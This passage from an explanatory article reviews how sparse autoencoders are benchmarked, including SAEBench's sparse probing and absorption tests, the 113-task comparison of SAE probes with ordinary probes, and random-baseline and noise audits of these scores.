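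A separate test for absorption is useful because ordinary sparse probing barely detects it. If a latent fires on 95% of words starting with S and on no others, its accuracy on a balanced test is 97.5%, but anyone using it to find every S word would miss one in twenty. With a larger k, the probe may add the absorbing latent and hide these misses entirely.

First letters make good test cases because every token has a known answer, but they cover only 26 concepts, all about spelling. An SAE could have little absorption for first letters and a lot in its latents for professions or emotions. The test also produces a sparse probing score for first letters at k = 1, which *Feature Hedging* (2025) calls interesting in its own right.

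### What each test uses the decoder for

Sparse probing and automated interpretability use only the values of the latents, so they need only the encoder. The other six tests also use the decoder.

| Test | Capability | Role of the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Concept detection | None |
| Feature absorption | Concept detection | Shows how much each latent contributes along p |
| Automated interpretability | Interpretability | None |
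| Loss recovered | Reconstruction | Rebuilds the activation for the model |
| Unlearning | Disentanglement | Puts the edited latents back into the model |
| RAVEL | Disentanglement | Puts the edited latents back into the model |
| SCR | Disentanglement | Removes latents from the activation that a probe reads |
| TPP | Disentanglement | Removes latents from the activation that a probe reads |

All six of these tests are designed for a decoder that rebuilds the vector the encoder read, which is true of SAEs but not of transcoders. SCR and TPP measure only the effect on a probe. The edited activation never passes through the rest of the model, so these two tests do not show that the model's behaviour would change.

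Chanin confirmed this division for six tests, including sae-probes, a larger version of sparse probing. He shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent kept its value but received another latent's direction. Sparse probing accuracy at k = 5 went from 0.858 to 0.857, automated interpretability stayed at 0.790, and the sae-probes score did not change. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290 and SCR from 0.208 to about zero. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, though its score had varied a lot between runs even before the shuffle.

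An SAE can thus get an excellent sparse probing score with a useless decoder. This is acceptable for researchers who only want to detect concepts, but it is a problem if they also want to use the latents to change the model's behaviour.

### The 35 probing tasks

The sparse probing test has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets:

| Dataset | What the probe must predict |
|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | A person's profession, from a short biography |
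| Amazon Reviews | The product category, or whether the review is positive |
| Europarl | The language of a text |
| GitHub | The programming language of a piece of code |
| AG News | The topic of a news article |

Karvonen and colleagues turn each class into its own task, such as distinguishing dentists from a mix of other professions. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, all cut to 128 tokens. They skip the first 150 characters of each GitHub file because a licence notice there could reveal the answer or take up most of the text.

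SAEBench then runs the usual k-sparse procedure for k = 1, 2 and 5, averaging each latent over the text's tokens. It focuses on k = 1. The score is the average accuracy across tasks.

Because the tasks concern whole texts, a latent could detect the end of a quotation or a particular step in a calculation very well without affecting the score. The tasks are also fairly easy for an ordinary probe. A probe on the whole residual stream of Pythia-1B reached 94% accuracy.

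Chanin later ran the test five times on each of four public SAEs. His averages give an idea of typical scores:

| SAE | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, about 16,000 latents | 0.756 | 0.804 | 0.871 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, about 65,000 latents | 0.722 | 0.773 | 0.852 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16, about 32,000 latents | 0.782 | 0.825 | 0.869 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 6, about 32,000 latents | 0.700 | 0.776 | 0.822 |

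The rows for different models aren't a fair comparison of SAEs, since the models may differ in how well they represent the concepts. The two Gemma SAEs read the same layer, and the wider one did worse at every k, possibly because it spreads each concept over more latents. The gap shrinks from 3.4 percentage points at k = 1 to 1.9 at k = 5, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

### How the SAEs scored

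Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with L0 ranging from about 20 to 1,000. All were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so training data cannot explain differences in score. The main results are for the widest SAEs on Gemma.

Sparse probing separated these SAEs poorly. The scores fell within a narrow band across designs, widths and values of L0.

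All the SAEs did clearly better than a probe on k raw entries of the residual stream, which scored 0.65 on Gemma. This shows that the SAEs concentrate information about the concepts, but raw entries are a weak baseline, of the same kind that Gao and colleagues used. A stronger baseline is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The SAEs' advantage over PCA was smallest at k = 1, the setting on which the main analysis relies, and grew substantially as k rose to 5. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be especially good at capturing concepts that need several latents.

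SAEBench also compared SAEs for the trained Pythia-1B with SAEs for the same model before training, when its weights were random. The SAEs for the trained model did much better at sparse probing, while those for the untrained model scored close to or below its raw residual stream. So the score reflects something the model learned. But an ordinary probe on the untrained model's residual stream reached 84% accuracy, presumably because even random layers pass on information about which words a text contains, and a few telltale words may be enough for many of these tasks.

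Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, did best on sparse probing at the usual sparsity levels (an L0 of about 40 to 200). The lead was small enough that Karvonen and colleagues call the same result "near best" in their online summary. Matryoshka SAEs had a much clearer advantage on absorption and on the disentanglement tests, although Chanin later found two of those tests, SCR and TPP, unreliable.

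The nesting explains the result on absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the smallest dictionary had 2,048 latents and had to reconstruct every activation without the other latents. If it has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", the "starts with S" latent has to fire on "short" to keep the error down. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents instead of the number on each token. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, and the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train.

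The widest SAEs of the original ReLU design, with an L0 above 200, had the best scores at k = 1. That is more active latents than most researchers use. Yet ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstruction and trailed every other design on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP, so a researcher who chose an SAE by its k = 1 score alone would have picked one that did badly on most of the suite. These SAEs may have scored well because sparse probing does not penalize a latent for firing too often. Chanin and colleagues found that in SAEs with a high L0, first-letter latents fired on most of the right words but also on many wrong ones.

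Reconstruction was no better a guide to the other results. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered and Matryoshka was fifth of seven, almost the reverse of their positions on absorption. Wider dictionaries improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every design, but they worsened absorption for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR for most. In the trial version's results for Gemma 2 2B, wider SAEs did worse on sparse probing in early layers and had mixed results in later ones.

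Some comparisons between designs depended on training details. In December 2024, Karvonen and colleagues reported that ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs. After they improved their training method for ReLU SAEs, these had the most absorption of any design. They believe the first result came from the large number of dead latents in the earlier SAEs, which never fire and so cannot absorb anything.

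The results on Pythia-160M also differed from those on Gemma for every test that uses labelled concepts, including sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents professions, spelling and similar concepts less robustly. If so, a low score may reflect the model more than the SAE. They advise anyone testing a new design to train several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside comparable SAEs of existing designs, because many scores vary strongly with L0.

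### A diagnostic test and no overall score

Karvonen and colleagues say that most of their tests relate to practical problems, but they describe sparse probing and feature absorption as diagnostic. A researcher with 4,000 labelled texts doesn't need an SAE to recognize French or Python, because an ordinary probe trained on those texts will usually be more accurate than one latent. The sparse probing score is useful because it measures whether the dictionary has a latent close to a concept, even though it was trained without labels for that concept.

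Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several tasks in the suite, but keep those tasks to cover a range of criteria. On RAVEL, for example, a method trained with labels to find the right directions scored 0.87, while Chanin measured about 0.70 for each of two Gemma Scope SAEs. Keeping such a test can make sense because the comparison with a supervised method shows how much room for improvement there is, and the test can still rank one SAE above another. But a high rank among SAEs is no evidence that an SAE is the best tool for the task.

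Karvonen and colleagues also decline to combine the eight results into one number. Users want different things from an SAE, the tests have different scales and amounts of noise, and any choice of weights would be arbitrary. For example, if a researcher averages variance explained with one minus the absorption rate for the two SAEs above, Matryoshka scores 0.825 and BatchTopK scores 0.615. Nearly all of that gap comes from absorption, because absorption differs by 44 points and reconstruction by two. BatchTopK would score higher only if reconstruction had more than 95% of the weight. That weighting might be reasonable for someone who needs accurate reconstructions and never looks at individual latents.

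Since the paper came out, the developers of the *SAE Bench* software package have added sae-probes, a second version of sparse probing. The package now lists nine evaluations, though it is still advertised as having eight. Sae-probes uses the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled, which researchers can also run on their own with a separate package, *SAE Probes Benchmark*. The newer version also uses cross-validation to set the strength of the penalty on the probe's weights, trying several strengths on held-out parts of the training data. Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable. For the smaller Gemma SAE in the table above, Chanin measured an accuracy of 0.871 at k = 5 on the original tasks and 0.806 on the 113 tasks.

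## The 113-task study: SAE probes against ordinary probes

The 113 tasks in sae-probes come from a study by Kantamneni and colleagues, who asked whether someone who needs a classifier should train it on an SAE's latents or on the model's raw activations. Researchers already use probes for tasks such as detecting unsafe behaviour, so better probes from SAE latents would have been direct evidence that SAEs are useful.

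It was plausible that SAE probes would do better when labels are scarce. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 entries, so with 20 labelled texts a linear probe can fit the labels perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of which will do badly on new texts. If the SAE has a latent for the concept, a probe on that latent has to learn only one weight and an offset, and 20 texts may be enough. The encoder loses some information and cannot add any, but it might make up for that by making the probe less likely to fit the labels in a way that fails on new texts.

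### Choosing a method on validation data

The tasks concern people, places, headlines, grammar, logic, medicine, code and more. The texts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the average test set has 1,945 examples. Every probe reads the activation at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layer where ordinary probes did best.

For the SAE probes, Kantamneni and colleagues ran the usual k-sparse procedure with k = 16 and k = 128 on three Gemma Scope SAEs, with about 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. This gave six SAE probes per task. They compared these with five methods that use the raw activation:

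- logistic regression, the ordinary linear probe
- PCA regression, which first reduces the activation to its leading PCA directions
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

A simple comparison of average scores would miss the possibility that SAE probes are better on some tasks and worse on others. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore measured how much a researcher would gain by adding SAE probes to the methods they already have. The researcher picks whichever method has the highest AUC on validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training, and then uses that method on the test set:

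gain = (test AUC of the method picked from all eleven) − (test AUC of the method picked from the ordinary five)

Suppose logistic regression has the best validation AUC of the ordinary methods, 0.91, and a test AUC of 0.90, while an SAE probe has a validation AUC of 0.92 and a test AUC of 0.88. A researcher with both would pick the SAE probe for its higher validation AUC, and the gain in test AUC would be −0.02.

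If the comparison used the best test AUC from each set, the gain could never be negative, and luck would often make it positive. If all eleven methods were equally good and each measured AUC had an independent random error of about 0.01, the best of eleven would beat the best of five by about 0.004 on average. Kantamneni and Engels, the study's two lead authors, wrote in a post about it that they had made a version of this mistake. SAE probes at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but they could not reliably use validation data to identify the cases where SAE probes were better.

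The procedure has small biases in both directions. Kantamneni and colleagues chose their values of k and L0 partly from test results, which favours the SAE probes. On the other hand, adding six methods gives six more chances for a probe to do well on the validation data by luck. This second bias can't explain the outcome, because the best SAE probe also did worse than the best ordinary probe in a direct comparison.

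### Ordinary and difficult conditions

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced labels, an SAE probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. The other 99 tasks kept their ordinary probes, so their scores did not change, and on average the SAE probes did worse on the 14 tasks than the ordinary probes they replaced.

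Kantamneni and colleagues had not expected SAEs to help much when good data are plentiful. Their main interest was in four harder conditions:

| Condition | What changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples | Gain from adding SAE probes | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | Gain from adding SAE probes | No average gain |
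| Label noise | 11 shares of flipped training labels, from 0% to 50% | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe worse on average |
| Covariate shift | Test texts of a different kind from the training texts, on 8 tasks | One SAE probe against logistic regression | SAE probe often worse |

The last two rows use a direct comparison because the validation data would mislead the researcher. Under label noise the validation labels are wrong too, and under covariate shift the validation texts do not resemble the test texts.

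With only a few examples, many methods had a perfect validation AUC, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. The SAE probe still brought no average improvement, even though the argument about fewer weights should apply best when data is scarce.

The results for ordinary conditions, scarce data, class imbalance and label noise also held on Llama 3.1 8B, with a single SAE of 128,000 latents. On a few Llama tasks, the SAE probe had a larger advantage than on any Gemma task. Kantamneni and colleagues did not repeat the covariate shift test on Llama, so that result comes from one model and eight tasks.

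A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the post by Kantamneni and Engels, argued that using a single layer for every task is unfair to SAEs. A model might represent a concept with a few clean features in layer 12 but only through many weak correlations in layer 20. An ordinary probe can add up the weak correlations, which a probe limited to 16 latents cannot do. Someone who replied agreed in principle but expected this to make little difference. Nobody in the exchange had run the test, which would require letting the researcher choose from each method at several layers.

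### Why the SAE probes transferred poorly

SAE probes seemed likely to handle covariate shift well, because a probe on a few meaningful latents should be less able to rely on quirks of the training texts. Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why SAE probes failed to show this advantage on three tasks. One language model described the eight latents whose means differed most between the classes, and another ranked them by relevance to the task. The researchers then removed the least relevant latents one by one.

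This pruning improved AUC on two of the tasks. Cutting the probe to its most relevant latent gave the 0.024 gain mentioned earlier on the "living room" task, where the new sentences were in French, and pruning gave a gain of 0.052 on a task about matching questions with answers. Pruning failed on the third task, identifying politicians among historical figures. In the paper's main text, AUC "increases" by 0.077 on this task, but the result is treated as a failure in both the appendix and the surrounding argument, so AUC probably decreased. That probe seems to have needed all eight latents.

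The improvements were small compared with the damage from the shift. The most relevant "living room" latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", did not include the condition that the mentions must be in certain languages. Removing irrelevant latents cannot fix a relevant latent that covers only part of the concept.

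The descriptions were also an imperfect guide to which latents would transfer. A latent for computer systems and engineering had an AUC of 0.92 on the original sentences and 0.45 on the French ones, which is worse than chance, so ranking it seventh of eight made sense. But the latent ranked last, supposedly about scientific experiments, had the highest AUC in French, at 0.65. Either its description was wrong or the French test set had some quirk that the latent responded to.

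### Reading every token

The negative result came from probes that read only the last token, so it might not hold for probes that read the whole text. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a dataset about biological weapons. They took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text, so their probe could use a latent that was active on any of them. For a fair comparison, they did the same with each entry of the raw activation.

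Kantamneni and colleagues found that this second step makes for a weak baseline, since single entries of the residual stream rarely correspond to concepts. They trained a better one, an attention probe, which learns both where to look and what to look for:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ), where the weights aₜ are the softmax of q·xₜ over all tokens t

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The learned vector q determines how much each token counts, v measures the concept at each token, and softmax turns the values q·xₜ into positive weights that add up to one. On the task of recognizing places in Manhattan, the attention probe had an AUC of 0.872, compared with 0.780 for an ordinary last-token probe.

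The choice of baseline made a large difference to how often SAE probes came out ahead:

| SAE probe | Ordinary probe | Share of tasks on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two on validation data | Better of last-token and attention probe on validation data | 8.7% |

These percentages are based on a small number of tasks. The paper describes a random sample of 60, but its detailed results list 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The exact win rates are therefore uncertain, though SAE probes lost on most tasks in every row.

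Gallifant and colleagues (2025) pooled information from all tokens, converted each latent to a binary value and trained on the whole dictionary, and their SAE probes beat a last-token baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried binary values in their own multi-token test, performance got worse. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the two studies need not contradict each other, because they also differ in data, classifiers and selection of latents, and that pooling alone does not explain the disagreement.

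Later work suggests that the baselines in the 113-task study still had room for improvement. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reused 12 of the tasks and reports a median AUC of 0.944 for the original logistic regression and 0.969 for one family of attention probes. The researchers' own simple linear probe reached only 0.814. An SAE probe with an AUC of 0.90 would easily beat that linear probe but fall well short of the original logistic regression, so the conclusion can depend on the quality of the baseline.

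### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a related test on a single, practically important task: detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B using about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some test prompts contained jailbreaks (text meant to get a model to ignore its safety training) that were absent from the training data. Others looked harmful but were innocent, such as a request to put a harmful-sounding sentence in capital letters.

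An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of prompts. No single SAE latent fit even the training set well. A probe on about 20 latents did, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kind as the training set, but it was distinctly worse on the new kinds. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of its latents, and these did worse on the shifted prompts than probes on the original activation. A reconstruction probe isn't limited to a few latents, so its lower score suggests that the SAE discarded some relevant information, in addition to any harm from spreading the concept over many latents.

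The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They said their probing results alone would not have justified this, but that other negative results, including those of Kantamneni and colleagues, also supported it. The two studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, but the studies used different data and different versions of the model.

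Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disagreed with the team about what such experiments can show. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not beat an ordinary probe, because a classifier that depends on only a few concepts does not necessarily generalize better. He thought the experiments mainly tested the assumption that it does. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a close second would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap meant the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. The team was less definite in its post, where it allowed that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept. In that case, the SAE could be working as intended while the probe mixes many concepts together.

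Artificial data with known features can remove this uncertainty. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports that linear probes detected such features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE design. The labels match the true features exactly, so a mismatch between human and model concepts cannot explain the gap. The probe figure covers only the 4,096 most common features, which may raise the probes' score somewhat. Still, the result makes it likely that SAE imperfections account for part of the gap on real models. Marks is probably right that mismatched concepts account for another part, since there is little reason for a model to have a feature for "appeared on the front page of a newspaper".

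### Concepts that nobody has labelled

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) defends SAEs differently, accepting the probing results but denying that they matter for the best use of SAEs. It argues that SAEs have mostly failed on tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance, such as detecting basketball players or making a model more flattering, but have succeeded where the researcher wants to discover the concept, as in "What makes people click on a headline?" An ordinary probe needs labels for a particular concept, so it cannot produce a list of candidates.

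Their main example is Movva and colleagues' method for generating hypotheses from text. The researcher trains an SAE on numerical representations of, say, news headlines, selects the latents that best predict how many readers clicked, and has a language model describe each one. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several alternatives, including asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

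Discovery can also use latents that are too flawed for classification. If a latent for surprise misses a third of surprising headlines, a classifier built on it misses them too. But a researcher who only wants an idea to test can relabel the headlines for surprise without the latent, then check whether surprise predicts clicks.

Peng and colleagues explain the failures by noting that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This explanation is incomplete, because putting the information in a more convenient form could still have helped when data were scarce, and only the tests showed that it did not.

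The distinction between known and unknown concepts answers the broad claim that SAEs are useless, but it doesn't show that they are the best tool for discovery. That requires a separate comparison with strong baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues made two such comparisons when they used SAEs to look for unknown problems in their datasets.

In the first case, the dataset was supposed to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. The most predictive latent had an AUC of 0.82 but seemed to fire mainly on full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same clue without an SAE, by running their ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and finding that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

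The second dataset, CoLA, labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent fired on sentences such as "He will can go", which CoLA labels grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. The ordinary probe also flagged many mislabelled sentences. On mislabelled sentences, the latent agreed with the corrected labels much more often than the ordinary probe did, perhaps because the probe had learned from the errors. But the two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on correctly labelled sentences.

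In both cases, researchers could make the same discovery with an ordinary probe, but only after learning from an SAE what to look for. Kantamneni and Engels say the SAE was considerably easier to use because public tools already provide descriptions of latents. They also think their alternative could miss a quirk that is only the second or third strongest influence on the probe. Smith and colleagues similarly learned from a latent for question marks that only their harmless prompts contained questions, and they were not sure they would have noticed this with linear probes alone. This supports SAEs as a convenient tool for exploring data, which is a weaker claim than saying they find things other methods cannot.

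Marks describes a use that falls between the two categories. A researcher may know which concept is causing a problem but have no data that isolate it. For example, the biased probe in the SCR test is trained only on male professors and female nurses. No probe trained on those labels can separate gender from profession, but a person could read the descriptions of the latents and remove the ones about gender. Marks adds that deleting gendered words also works well on this task, which makes the task weaker evidence for SAEs.

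### Classifying texts and ranking dictionaries

Sparse probing could rank dictionaries well even if SAE latents are not the best input for a classifier. Suppose an ordinary probe has an AUC of 0.95 on some task, and the best single latents of two dictionaries have AUCs of 0.90 and 0.75. Neither dictionary is worth using as a classifier, but the first has a latent that matches the concept more closely. Since SAE training uses no labels, this is also some evidence that the first dictionary has good latents for concepts nobody has labelled. This discovery argument gives a reason to care about sparse probing scores even if SAE probes always lose to ordinary ones.

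Later researchers have used the same methods for both purposes. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares SAE probes with linear and attention probes as classifiers. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses average accuracy on the 113 tasks to compare dictionaries. Other researchers have since run the tasks on transcoders.

Kantamneni and colleagues designed their study to test SAE probes as classifiers, and it offers limited evidence for ranking SAE designs. They compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that improvements in reconstruction had not carried over to probing. Alternatively, some designs may have been better but the test was too noisy to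 detect it, a question that Chanin's later audit addressed.

SAE width had almost no effect on the average AUC, though narrower SAEs did very slightly better. A higher L0 clearly helped, and increasing k kept improving results on nearly all tasks up to k = 512. Anyone building a classifier can therefore choose a high L0, but ranking two SAE designs requires matching their L0 first.

On some of the tasks, a latent can also score well without representing the concept being tested. One latent, which a language model described as responding to mathematical and programming notation, had an AUC of about 0.99 on each of the three tasks about news topics and a perfect AUC on a task about whether a text is short. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it was separating the news texts by their length. Ordinary probes can use length too, so both methods have access to it when the aim is to compare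 classifiers. But if the tasks are used to rank dictionaries, an SAE can appear to represent news topics when it may only have a latent that tracks length.

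## Does a higher score mean a better dictionary? Random baselines and an audit

If a latent that tracks text length can score well on news topics, a high sparse probing score doesn't guarantee that an SAE has learned the concepts being tested. The score can still be useful for ranking SAEs if better SAEs usually score higher and the differences are larger than the noise. Two studies from 2026 tested whether these conditions hold. Korznikov and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built SAEs with random parts and checked whether they scored badly. Chanin audited six SAEBench tests by repeating them on the same SAE, running three of them on artificial data with known features, and tracking how scores changed during training.

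### SAEs with random parts

SAE training starts from random weights and adjusts both the encoder and the decoder. Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE in which one half learned nothing or very little:

- In the Frozen Decoder, every decoder column keeps its random starting direction, and only the encoder learns.
- In the Frozen Encoder, every latent keeps responding to a random direction, and only the decoder learns.
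- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, both halves learn, but each decoder column must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

The idea for the Soft-Frozen Decoder came from observing how an ordinary JumpReLU SAE trains. After 5% of training, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance in activations, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder columns were still close to their initial values.

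The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and an L0 of 160. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs, averaged over three training seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a run):

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
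| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues say in their abstract that the baselines match trained SAEs in sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), causal editing with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72) and automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). But the probing and RAVEL figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The Frozen Decoder nearly matches it on probing but is far behind on RAVEL. The Soft-Frozen Decoder matches it on RAVEL but is six points behind on probing.

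The probing gap reported in the abstract is also uncertain. Across seeds, the k = 1 scores had a standard deviation of 0.026 for the fully trained SAEs and 0.014 for the Frozen Decoder. With three seeds each, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.02 to 0.08. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, and also with one as large as many that researchers report between SAE designs.

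Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison with JumpReLU SAEs, at layer 19 of the same model and in Llama 3 8B. Averaging over all six combinations of design and layer, and giving each baseline its better choice of random starting directions, produces a clearer order:

| SAE | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.768 | 0.875 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.724 | 0.805 |
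| Frozen Decoder | 0.708 | 0.799 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.685 | 0.775 |

The Frozen Encoder is the most informative of these baselines for sparse probing because the probe uses only the encoder's output. With a frozen decoder, training can still change the detectors. The significance tests support this distinction. At k = 1, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 11 of 12 comparisons with a random encoder, but in only 10 of 18 comparisons with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder. In one of those ten, the baseline had collapsed and scored exactly 0.5.

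Still, a Frozen Encoder does surprisingly well. At k = 1, its random detectors achieve about 70% of the trained SAE's margin over guessing, which scores 0.5.

### How random the baselines are

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is less random than it sounds. A column with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction r can be written as

w = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in so large a space a random r is almost perpendicular to any particular feature (the typical cosine similarity is about 0.02). Training can therefore point u almost exactly at the feature and give the column a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it.

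Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any column can reach a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and conclude that the baseline must succeed without learning meaningful directions. The calculation rules out an exact match, but not a similarity of 0.6.

Their follow-up experiment is better evidence for their view. They raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, which lowers the best possible match with a feature from about 0.6 to 0.31. Variance explained fell from 0.785 to 0.691, but probing accuracy at k = 1 fell only from 0.659 to 0.637. So the direction of the decoder columns seems to matter little for probing, which is expected because probing ignores the decoder.

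The RAVEL comparison has a different weakness outside layer 12. RAVEL averages two scores, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts alone. An edit that does nothing should get about 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. At layer 19, every SAE in the study scored between 0.491 and 0.512, whether fully trained or partly random. The baselines match the trained SAE there, possibly because none of the edits worked.

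A related test randomizes the language model instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs trained on Pythia models with random weights often got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the real models. Sparse probing separated the two better in SAEBench, where SAEs for the trained Pythia-1B clearly outscored those for the untrained one.

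### Noise in repeated evaluations

Evaluating the same SAE twice with different random seeds gives slightly different scores, so a difference of that size between two SAEs isn't evidence that either is better. Chanin first ran each test five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents and computed how large a difference between two single runs must be before it is probably not due to chance.

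The calculation starts from the standard deviation s of the five scores. The difference between two independent runs varies more than one run does, by a factor of √2. For a 95% test with a known standard deviation, the threshold would be 1.96 × √2 × s, or 2.77s. But five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times s. Chanin therefore uses the t-distribution, which allows for this uncertainty and replaces 1.96 with 2.78:

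smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For the default sparse probing test at k = 1, s was 0.009, so the threshold is 0.035. A researcher therefore can't tell from single runs whether an SAE that scores 0.74 is better than one that scores 0.72. For sae-probes at k = 1, s was 0.001 and the threshold is 0.004. At k = 5 the two tests are closer, with thresholds of 0.012 and 0.008. Chanin suggests that sae-probes is steadier because it averages over many more datasets and chooses the probe's penalty by cross-validation.

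These thresholds belong to one SAE. Chanin measured the noise on three others, and applying his formula to the rounded standard deviations gives quite different values at k = 1:

| SAE | Threshold, default test | Threshold, sae-probes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, about 65,000 latents | 0.035 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 2 2B, about 16,000 latents | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| GPT-2 small, about 32,000 latents | 0.024 | 0.004 |
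| Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 latents | 0.012 | 0.012 |

On Llama, sae-probes was no steadier than the default test at k = 1. Chanin recommends recalculating the threshold for the specific SAE when a comparison is close.

Repeating the evaluation lowers the threshold. If the researcher runs each SAE S times and compares averages, the formula becomes t × s × √(2/S), where t depends on S. This gives about 2.3s for three runs and 1.5s for five. (Chanin's text gives roughly 1.6s and 1.0s, which are lower than his formula implies.)

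On the default test at k = 1, the five-run averages of the two Gemma SAEs differ by 0.034, well above the five-run threshold of about 0.013, so the narrower SAE does score higher on that test. On sae-probes, however, both averaged 0.763. A difference far larger than the noise can therefore still depend on the choice of tasks and on how the test processes each text.

The threshold also doesn't account for variation between training runs. Someone comparing two SAE designs usually trains each once, and a second run would give a somewhat different SAE. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports results for SAEs trained five times on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one setting, accuracy at k = 1 on the 113 tasks had a standard deviation of 0.004 between training seeds, about four times the evaluation noise on Chanin's Gemma SAEs. Putting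 0.004 into the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.016 for comparing two designs trained once each.

Training noise varies a lot between studies. Naihin and Stambler found standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.013 over three seeds, so the improvement of more than 14 points from their new encoder is far too large to be noise. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the standard deviations for fully trained SAEs were 0.026 to 0.039, and it isn't clear why they were so much higher.

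### Artificial data with known features

A test could give the same score every time and still measure the wrong thing. To check this, Chanin used *SynthSAEBench*, which he had developed with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. It generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features, each a fixed direction in a space of 768 dimensions. For each activation, it follows these steps:

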